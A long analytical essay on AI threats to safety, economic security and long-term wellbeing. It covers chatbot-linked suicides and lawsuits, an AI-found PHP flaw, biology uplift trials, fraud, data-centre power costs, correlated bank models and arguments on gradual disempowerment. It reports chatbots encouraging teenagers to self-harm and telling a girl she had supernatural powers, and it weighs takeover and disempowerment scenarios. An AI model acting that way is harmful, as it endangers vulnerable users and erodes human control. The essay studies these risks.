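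A suicide that follows chatbot use may be a coincidence. If three-quarters of teenagers have used AI companions, then about three-quarters of those who die by suicide will have used them too, even if the companions have no effect. Distress may also lead teenagers to use chatbots. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. It also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7 per cent said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is alarming, and it is the closest thing to a measure of frequency, but it depends on respondents' memory and interpretation and does not show how many acted on the encouragement.

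Doctors face the same difficulty with individual patients. In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a racing heart, and had been ill for a week without any sleep. Infection or lack of sleep can also disturb the mind, so doctors had to investigate her physical health too. Newspaper accounts seldom include such details. The review *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed. It urges caution in inferring dependence from journalists' descriptions.

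Chatbots could still kill a few vulnerable people while helping or barely affecting everyone else. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A study that averaged results over all users, or tested only single replies, could miss them.

Courts can deal with such cases because they consider one death at a time, but they have decided very little so far. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a case-by-case record published by an app maker, reports that by 25 October 2026 no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Character.AI settled cases with families, but a settlement is not a finding of fault, and the company has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Garcia told the senators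 that the court in her case had so far rejected the defence that a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The number of suits is growing quickly. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they should not count as eight independent investigations. Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

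Durbin wanted Congress to create a federal right to sue AI companies for harm their products cause. "If you put a price on this conduct, it'll change," he told the parents. His remedy suits the current evidence fairly well, because a court can examine one child's chat logs while researchers are still working out the average effect.

### Attacks on services people depend on

An AI-assisted cyberattack can hurt people who don't use AI. AI can help attackers find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code that exploits it. If the attackers then lock staff out of the records, treatment is delayed. Whether anyone is injured depends on what happens after the code is written, including how well the hospital manages with paper records.

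More than 100,000 software flaws entered public records between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to the technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that share has stayed much the same.

People usually report flaws so that others can fix them, so the recorded total partly depends on how hard defenders are looking, and a rise is not necessarily cause for alarm. But even if the share that attackers use stays at 1.4 per cent, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would double the number they use, from about 700 to about 1,400.

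In October 2026 the public learned of two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers working with AI had found the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in, then steal data, change pages or leave a hidden way back in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the first reports. News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei, 2026).

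PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October. Amazon later found that somebody had tried the attack four days before the release, on servers it runs as decoys for intruders. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release and noted that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A published fix also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* could confirm successful attacks only on decoys. The two reports are compatible, because attackers can probe a huge number of servers without getting into many of them.

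Irei asks whether this was a real emergency or an overreaction. The low number of known break-ins cannot settle the question. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes a worldwide rush to install the fix, and if that rush worked, there would be few known break-ins even if the threat had been serious. People certainly lost access to some websites for a while because of the precautions.

The marginal risk from AI is harder to work out than the word "emergency" suggests. AI helped people find flaws that were already in PHP. Without it, the flaws might have stayed hidden for years, or a criminal might have found them first and told nobody. So AI probably increased the danger for a few days in October and then reduced it for websites that installed the fix, but not for those that never update.

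*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* rates the evidence of AI-related cyberattacks as strong and finds that incidents are rising fast. But an attack that used AI might have happened anyway. Bengio and colleagues found that AI was contributing to the speed and scale of attacks, but its effect on their frequency was unknown because better detection could also explain the increase. Their evidence predates the 2026 surge. The surge makes it more likely that AI is increasing the number of attacks, but it does not measure that effect.

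António Guterres's warning in 2023 of "horrific levels of deaths and destruction" describes the far end of a chain of events, and PHP2Shell supplies evidence only for the beginning of it. His remark that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting UN operations fits better with what investigators have since recorded. (An AI agent that breaks into a system without instructions from anyone raises a different problem, that of human control.)

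### Help with biological and chemical weapons

Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that AI could make it "easier to build chemical or biological weapons". This is a claim about how much risk AI adds, and researchers have tested it more directly than either of the other two dangers. They give one group AI and another only the internet, set both a harmless task that resembles part of the weapons work, and measure the difference in results, which is called uplift.

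When Sunak spoke, little evidence supported his warning. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage. In an exercise at the research organisation RAND, attack plans made with AI were no more viable than those made without it.

Later models do much better at the parts of the work that people can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often scored higher by themselves than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available.

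In the largest public trial of laboratory work, by contrast, access to AI did not raise the completion rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Half could use the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the formula, this is a marginal effect of minus 1.4 percentage points. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

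The trial recorded only nine successes, so its margin of error is wide. AI could have reduced the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, which suggests some benefit short of completion.

AI that helps with planning can increase the danger even if hands-on laboratory skill remains an obstacle. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person has a 10 per cent chance of producing a sound plan and, with one, a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is 0.5 per cent. If AI raises the first figure to 40 per cent and leaves the second unchanged, the overall chance becomes 2 per cent, which is still low but four times what it was. The laboratory obstacle makes the absolute increase smaller but does not cancel it. If people could already plan well using the internet alone,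 though, AI would add little.

The trial found no such increase, and part of the reason may be that the advice was bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' conversations with the models. It finds that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice at important points and that models of 2026 no longer make those mistakes. A repeat of the trial today might well find a larger effect. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which would make inexperience little protection. Chan and colleagues think practical skill remains a substantial barrier, and they know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that researchers then made and tested.

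Most of these trials study novices, who may not be the people to worry about most. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. This wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended, because the same research can serve medicine. Trained people can judge an answer and act on it, and Chan and colleagues expect them to gain speed and breadth, whereas novices gain basic information. A well-equipped state may gain relatively little from AI and still pose a large absolute danger. Gounder (2026), a physician, points out in *Anthropic report* that no law required the company to act.

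Evidence on chemical weapons is thinner because researchers have studied them less. Chan and colleagues cite a model built for drug discovery that, once redirected, listed tens of thousands of possible toxic molecules within hours. Someone would still have to make one of these molecules and test it.

AI now makes the computer work easier, as Sunak warned it could, but whether it makes the weapon itself easier to build remains uncertain. No trial has measured whether the availability of help makes more people try, which is also part of the risk.

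### Old crimes under a new name

Sceptics can object that officials are relabelling familiar crimes. Fraud, hacking and the grooming of children are already illegal, and police and courts know how to deal with them. Nobody calls satnavs a threat because burglars use them. Bengio and colleagues give this objection some support, since they found that AI had mostly made existing kinds of cyberattack faster or larger and had not created new ones. Calling these crimes AI threats can also do harm if it leads a government to set up an AI programme when hospitals mainly need money to replace old software.

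The usual reply is that a large enough change in scale or speed changes the problem itself. A hospital that can repair ten serious software flaws a month is exposed if sixteen appear, even if all are of a familiar type. A fix that takes a week to install is adequate when attackers need a month to exploit a flaw, but too late for anyone attacked on the second day. And while a cruel person writing to children can reach only a few of them, a design fault in a chatbot recurs in every conversation that triggers it.

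This reply is sound as reasoning, but it needs supporting figures in each case. It is strongest for software flaws, where the number has doubled, although the number of people hurt is unknown. For biological weapons, it relies on computer tasks and on the improvement in models since the 2025 trial. The question behind the objection, how many of these crimes would have happened anyway, is fair and is the same as the question of marginal risk.

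Garcia told the senators that an adult who had sent her son the same sexual messages as the chatbot would be in prison. Because no person had sent them, the crime had no obvious culprit. Doe met the same problem when she took her son to a psychologist. She remembered the response as "this is a chatbot, like this isn't real".

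## Threats to economic security apart from jobs

"Economic security" can refer to households or to a nation, and a speaker can switch between the two meanings while using the same phrase. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, meant household security when he asked Congress for better "economic security programs", such as emergency payments to people who lose their work to AI. His subject was job loss, but scams, refused loans and higher electricity bills also threaten household security.

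"Our economic security" can refer to families or to the state, and a speech can shift from one meaning to the other. For example, a minister might begin with a widow who sent her savings to a criminal using a cloned voice, then say that AI threatens "our economic security", and end by promising money for a domestic chip factory. Each statement may be true, but the factory will not recover the widow's savings or stop the next call. Listeners can catch the shift by asking whose losses the remedy would reduce.

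UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, made a milder version of this claim in June 2026, when it announced its yearly fraud figures under a headline calling fraud "a national security threat", reprinted in nocash.ro's *UK* (2026). Criminals had stolen £1.28 billion, which was a disaster for many victims but less than a tenth of one per cent of Britain's annual output. UK Finance had some reason to call this a national security threat, since it says stolen money typically funds organised crime. But the remedies that UK Finance (2026) proposed, such as making online marketplaces verify their sellers, are ordinary consumer protection, and they would also shift some of the cost from banks to technology companies.

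The two kinds of security can conflict. A government that wants to depend less on foreign AI may encourage companies to build data centres in its own country, and households may then pay for part of the electricity grid those centres need.

### Fraud

AI helps fraudsters mainly by reducing the effort needed to persuade victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, describes criminals using AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to make videos in which celebrities endorse fake investments. The centre counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time for 2025, recording 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of these losses. "Distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims a little over $5 million.

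People aged 60 and over filed one in seven of these complaints but suffered two-fifths of the losses. The average loss was $40,000 across all ages but about $112,000 for this group, an amount a retired person has little chance of earning back.

The AI-related losses were about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in total losses that PPC Land reported from the same data. The true share could be higher. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims did not realise AI was involved. That is plausible but unproven, because many of those scams may not have used AI. The true share could also be lower, since some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fake AI investment.

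beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion after adjusting for victims who never complain. This estimate is seven times the FBI's, as is the federation's total for all online crime. The federation therefore seems to have multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor, which corrects for unreported crimes but not for crimes in which the use of AI went unnoticed.

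Neither figure measures marginal risk, because some of these victims would have fallen for a scam that a person wrote. AI's contribution is also hard to isolate in British data. Losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576 million. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) reports UK Finance's explanation that AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. But losses from impersonation scams, where a cloned voice is most useful, fell by 12 per cent, though one might expect a large rise if AI were the main cause. Losses from investment fraud rose by 40 per cent. Banks may have become better at spotting impersonation, so AI could still be making fraudsters more effective.

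How much a household loses to fraud also depends on who has to cover the loss. British banks refunded 61 per cent of the money that customers were tricked into sending and nearly all of what criminals took without authorisation.

### Credit and insurance

Lenders and insurers use models to estimate how likely a customer is to default or make a claim, then decide whether to accept the customer and at what price. A model can estimate these risks more accurately than a clerk and still treat some people unfairly. For example, it may use a postcode or shopping habits as a stand-in for race, or identify which customers will tolerate a higher price.

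Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published a report on AI in July 2026. *英央行发布半年度评估* (2026), a summary by the Chinese financial site 金融界, lists bias, opaque pricing and personalised manipulation as dangers, and products that may suit customers better as a benefit. Sheldon Mills of the FCA called the situation an arms race and said regulators needed more power. The report recommended that the FCA assess, within three to six months, the risks from firms outside its remit and from AI models that people use to manage their own money.

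These warnings concern possible harm, which is harder to count than fraud. Fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone, but people wrongly turned down by a model may have nothing to report because they never learn why it happened.

### Electricity bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills. Extra demand means that grid operators run more expensive power stations, and it may require new transmission lines, whose cost utilities spread over all their customers. Lapp (2026), who heads Maryland's official consumer advocate, said customers there were bearing $2 billion of transmission costs, with little or no data centre load over which to spread them.

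PJM, the grid that covers much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, also has a capacity market, in which customers pay generators to promise to be available in a later year. A forecast of new data centres therefore raises the price before anyone builds them. Existing and expected data centres accounted for 9 per cent of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, according to the market monitor's figures in Utility Dive (2026). They also accounted for $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 auction, and Utility Dive reports that $6.2 billion of their share was for centres that did not yet exist. If companies cancel some of those centres, customers will have paid for capacity they didn't need.

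The average effect on household bills has been much smaller than these sums suggest. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports on a study of prices from 2010 to 2024. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a later estimate from researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. In the areas they studied, data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40. A household that uses ten megawatt-hours a year, close to the American average, would pay $17 more a year.

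The effect of data centres on electricity prices varies widely by area. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) describes research that found data centres raised wholesale prices by almost 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. The Cornell research also found that data centres paid only 38 per cent of the $8.25 billion in grid costs associated with their growth in 2025, and that residents bore most of the rest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households carried a disproportionate share. Fortune (2026) cites a study projecting that average US wholesale electricity costs will rise by between 6 and 29 per cent by the end of the decade, though part of that rise comes from cryptocurrency mining.

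More demand need not raise bills. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, argues that rates should fall when sales grow faster than costs. A utility that has costs of $100 million and sells a million megawatt-hours must charge $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data centre raises sales by 20 per cent and costs by 10 per cent, the price can fall to about $92. Burgess complains that some utilities combine new costs with old, lower sales figures, which keeps rates high. The MIT researchers' results give his argument some support, since they found an increase of 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities and none at cooperatives. The damage therefore depends partly on how regulators let utilities set their prices.

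More than 300 organisations have joined a White House pledge to protect ratepayers, and Anthropic has said it will cover the electricity price increases its data centres cause. EconoTimes notes that these announcements include no before-and-after household bills.

### Ten banks and one model

Central banks and financial regulators worry that AI could get many institutions into trouble at once. US federal documents on AI rarely mention finance, so most of these warnings come from elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, published a report on the subject in October 2025. The FSB listed dependence on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyber risks and poorly managed models among the main AI-related vulnerabilities in finance. The first two can arise even if every bank chooses its model sensibly.

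Suppose ten banks each use an AI model to judge loans, and each model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious error in any year. The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05, or 0.5 a year, whether or not the errors are related. The chance that all ten fail together is about one in ten trillion (0.05¹⁰) if the errors are independent, but 5 per cent if all ten banks use the same model and it fails them all at once.

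Banks might share only part of a system, such as a common data source. The third row of the table assumes that a shared flaw has a 1 per cent chance of affecting all ten banks, and that independent errors make up the rest of each bank's 5 per cent risk.

| How the errors are related | Expected failures a year | Chance of at least one | Chance of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 40% | About one in ten trillion |
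| Identical | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Partly shared | 0.5 | 34% | About 1% |

Even a small shared component can make simultaneous failure a realistic possibility. When all the banks use the same model, the danger is also easy to miss, because nothing goes wrong in 19 years out of 20. To a supervisor who counted failures, the system would look calmer than one in which the banks used different models.

Failures do more damage when they happen at the same time. If one bank misjudges its loans, others can lend to its customers and buy its assets. But if ten banks misjudge theirs at once, they all cut lending and try to sell the same assets, and the falling prices hurt even banks whose models were sound. Similarly, a borrower whom one lender wrongly refuses can try another, but if all the lenders use the same model, they will all make the same mistake.

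The example is deliberately extreme. Banks that buy the same model may give it different data, set different limits or have staff check its answers, and a model error does not necessarily cause a bank to fail. Still, a shared supplier has already caused large losses without AI or an attacker. Wealth Professional's *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* reports that Canadian regulators used the global IT outage of July 2024 as a case study, and puts the financial losses at about $5.4 billion.

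If AI agents that trade for many firms read the same news and draw the same conclusion, they may all sell at once, and the fall in prices may set off more selling. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is running simulations of this "herding". Its Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow "potentially rapidly" as firms deploy more advanced AI, according to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026).

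### The investment boom

Investment in AI also exposes the financial system to the technology. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years. The Bank expected about half of the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. AI debt issued in 2026 had reached about $450 billion by October, according to Dina's *‘Not everybody always wins’* (2026). The Bank estimates that the largest technology companies alone will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, or 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

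AI could also threaten economic security if it earns less than investors expect, or earns it too late, though most warnings concern what it will do if it works. AI share prices depend on expectations of strong profits for many years. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how a loss of confidence could spread. A narrow group of AI companies makes up a growing part of some share indices, and hedge funds have borrowed heavily to buy shares. If prices fall, these funds may have to sell, which would push prices down further. Workers whose pensions follow a share index are exposed to this risk even if they never chose to invest in AI.

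AI companies also invest in one another. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker can report $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. If the developer then fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a buyer. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned finance ministers about such "cross-investment" in August 2026 (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

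The boom also has benefits, which may outlast it. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports Bailey's view that AI investment has helped the British economy hold up better than expected. In July the Bank saw little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. Four months later it thought their demand for capital might be pushing up interest rates around the world, which would make households' mortgages more expensive. However, it considered energy prices a larger cause of higher rates in Britain.

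### Income and market power

A stable boom could still concentrate income. Training the most capable models costs so much that few companies can do it, and if customers have no good alternative, those companies can charge more than they could in a competitive market. Their shareholders receive much of the gain. People who own few shares may keep their jobs and wages but fall behind those shareholders, and they may pay more for services that depend on AI. If developers compete hard, more of the gain should go to customers as lower prices.

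Rising electricity prices are a small, measurable example of income moving towards owners. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that data centres had raised US wholesale power prices by 6.9 per cent by 2025. EconoTimes reports that roughly half of the extra payments would go to generators that would have run anyway. These generators receive the higher market price although their costs did not rise, so the extra money is a transfer from customers to the plants' owners.

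Senator Sanders's proposal to give workers stock in large companies would address this problem more directly than retraining does, because it would change who owns the gains. But it would do little for people outside those companies.

### Chips, models and permission to buy them

A state's economic security depends partly on whether it could manage without a foreign supplier. The FSB (2025) examined financial firms' reliance on a few AI suppliers in terms of criticality (how much stops if the supplier stops), concentration (how many users rely on the same supplier) and substitutability (how easily users can switch). These categories apply equally well to countries. If a tax office that uses a foreign model to draft letters lost access to it, staff could write the letters themselves, but an office that could no longer process returns without the model would have a serious problem.

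A country that loses access to new chips can keep using the ones it has, so the damage builds up over years, but it can lose a model it uses over the internet within hours. A downloaded model keeps working, though its users may not get improvements or repairs. Building data centres at home reduces dependence on foreign computing but not on the companies that make the chips, and most countries cannot make advanced chips themselves.

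An export control makes it illegal to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and has changed the terms several times. Whatever their military merits, such controls have economic costs for both sides. The seller's companies lose revenue that could have paid for research, and the buyer has to use worse chips or spend heavily on making its own. The controls also become less effective over time if they push buyers to find substitutes. Other countries, even friendly ones, can see that their own supply depends on the US government's decisions. The phrase "economic security" can refer both to export controls, which exploit other countries' dependence, and to domestic chip factories, which are meant to free a country from its own.

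### Would competition and existing supervision be enough?

A sceptic can accept all these mechanisms and still think that no new AI policy is needed. In this view, banks that use bad models should lose business to competitors, suppliers that offer better models should gain it, and financial supervisors already have the staff and legal powers to deal with the problems that competition doesn't fix.

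Competition improves individual models, but it can make simultaneous failure more likely. Suppose ten banks each use their own model, with a 5 per cent yearly chance of serious error, and a new model has a 2 per cent chance. Every bank has good reason to switch. If all ten do, the expected number of failures a year falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from almost nothing to 2 per cent. No bank would gain by going back to a worse model for the sake of variety, and only somebody who looks at all the banks together can see the problem.

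Investors could in principle impose some discipline on companies exposed to AI's dangers by avoiding their shares. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tests whether investors demand a higher return for holding such shares. Shen sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by type of risk and measured how each company's shares responded to the news. Only exposure to the category labelled misinformation reliably brought higher returns, and that category's peaks mostly reflected news about AI laws and policy. News about misuse or about social and economic harm had no reliable effect. This is weak evidence against the sceptic, since the social and economic category combines job losses with data centre spending, which could push shares in opposite directions.

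The case for supervision is stronger. The Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, citing the principles on managing model risk that it had issued for banks in 2023, before most of them had much generative AI. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, according to 中财网's *英国央行警示AI借贷激增加剧全球金融风险* (2026), but the Bank found that trouble had spread little between markets and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. This was a modest test, and a larger fall, or one that coincided with a cyberattack, would be harder to withstand.

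Supervisors do not think their present powers are complete. Britain has a regime for "critical third parties", which lets regulators oversee outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt finance. It would cover much of the shared-model problem, but in July 2026 the Bank was still stressing the need to put it into operation. Mills wanted more power for the FCA. FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) describes 12 practices that the FSB proposed for financial firms, two of which deal with cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB has since finalised the practices, but it can only recommend them.

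Financial supervisors can address only some of AI's threats to economic security. They can make a bank hold more capital or prepare for the loss of a supplier. But most payment scams in Britain begin outside the banks, on websites or by telephone, and electricity regulators decide what share of a new power line's cost households pay. A government worried about relying on foreign chips needs another supplier, which a central bank cannot provide.

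## Gradual threats to long-term wellbeing

A person can be safe and solvent and still be worse off because of AI. A retired teacher with a secure pension who has never lost money to a scam might see fewer friends than she used to, no longer be able to write a difficult letter without help, and find no one at the tax office who can explain a decision. These losses would not appear in crime or income figures. Wellbeing in this broad sense includes health, relationships, competence (being able to do things and judge them for oneself), self-government (having a real say in public decisions) and the prospects of people not yet born.

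These goods can conflict. An assistant that handles all of an old man's paperwork may reduce his stress but weaken his competence. Whether he is better off overall depends on how much he values each.

"Long-term" is ambiguous too. To a doctor it usually means the rest of a patient's life, while in writing on existential risk it can mean centuries. A minister who says that AI threatens "our long-term wellbeing" might mean that today's teenagers will be lonely at 50, or that humanity may have no future. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Governments also tend to give later harms less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss of £1 million counts as about £307,000 if it occurs in 40 years, when today's teenagers will be middle-aged, and about £52,000 if it occurs in 100 years.

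### Many small losses or one decisive event

Most accounts of how AI could destroy humanity involve a sudden disaster, typically caused by a superintelligent system that nobody can stop. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

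| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| Spread | Reaches nearly everything quickly | Moves through particular sectors, whose problems make one another worse |
| Suitable oversight | Central control of the most advanced development | Many bodies that watch their own sectors and share data |

Invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a country can survive any shock except the kind that comes once in a thousand years. Its chance of collapse over 30 years is about 3 per cent. If distrust, poverty and fragile computer systems weaken it until a once-in-50-years shock would cause collapse, the chance rises to about 45 per cent, even though shocks are no more frequent.

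Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made it almost impossible to agree on facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy at home to help one another. The cyberattack is itself enormous, so a sceptic could say that it, rather than the slow decline, causes most of the damage.

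She answers two other objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She thinks today's world is so closely connected that failures would spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. The pandemic also supports the objection, because societies recovered from it. The second is that the hypothesis may be too complicated to test. She replies that complexity is a reason to monitor more carefully, and that monitors could look for critical thresholds. She doesn't say where those thresholds lie, and until somebody proposes some, almost any bad news could count as support for the hypothesis.

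### Would institutions still need people?

People could also lose control of society without any collapse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because these institutions needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to people. Unlike a sudden loss of control, this process doesn't require any AI system to seize power. Each of the argument's six premises faces a serious objection.

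The argument that AI gradually threatens long-term wellbeing assumes that AI will become better or cheaper than people at nearly all useful work, and that competition will force firms and governments to use it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique, argues that this treats technology as if it determined its own use. Societies choose what to adopt, and the European Union, with its strong labour protections, may choose differently from the United States. Progress in 2026 has made the claim about AI's abilities much more plausible, but it has done less to support the claim about adoption. Still, a firm that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that automates.

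The second premise is that governments look after people because they depend on people's work. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, points to "rentier states", which live on oil money and can neglect their citizens. It exaggerates by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Norway is a stronger counterexample, because it has large oil revenues and its government answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which supports the paper's advice to pass such taxes before governments lose the incentive.

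Under the gradual disempowerment argument, people who no longer earn wages would also lose their economic power. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned and distribute the money. This is a good argument against the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own little could still lose theirs, and Davidson accepts that wealth could become extremely concentrated. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if she could no longer earn wages, she would depend entirely on the state to protect her property or pay her benefits.

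The fourth premise concerns culture. Ideas that made people unproductive used to put whole communities at a disadvantage, which limited how far those ideas spread. That limit disappears if AI does the work. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch. Davidson replies that people would still choose what to consume, and would copy those who were visibly flourishing. But this check can be slow, as smoking shows, and the culture people grow up in helps shape their tastes.

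Fifth, citizens would keep their political rights but achieve less with them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on the objection that voters and courts can correct course: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how this could fail. Institutions come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, so people keep the vote while automated processes make the decisions. Britain offers a partial precedent, as tax officials still collect money in the King's name although he has no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost their power through a civil war and a revolution, which suggests that people with power notice when it is under threat and fight for it.

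Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an automated system to claim debts from people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how the system treated its figures as correct unless recipients proved otherwise, while ministers heard little of the damage until its scale forced a Royal Commission. The scheme was eventually corrected, but too late for the people it had already harmed. Because it ran on simple arithmetic, the case shows that automation can delay accountability even without advanced AI, but it does not support the stronger claim that accountability will disappear.

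The last premise is that economic, cultural and political losses reinforce one another until they are global and permanent. Jedlička objects that both this account and Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse. They leave out protest, strikes and political conflict, although the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and Hollywood's writers won rules on AI by striking in 2023. He does not find this reassuring, because the conflict could itself be destructive. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, and if the argument is right, employers will need workers less. Laws that workers win while they still have leverage might remain in force after they lose it.

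Davidson thinks people can respond to these problems as they appear, because the problems would develop slowly and AI could help solve them. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control. He guesses that, if AI does what its developers intend, the disempowerment of all humans is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

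The full argument requires all six of its premises to be true. To take invented figures, if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 26 per cent. But most people could lose much of their influence if just the first three are true, and the chance of that would be 51 per cent. The critics' best objections apply to the final, global stage and are weaker against a future in which a small group stays in charge and everyone else matters less.

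### Companions and loneliness

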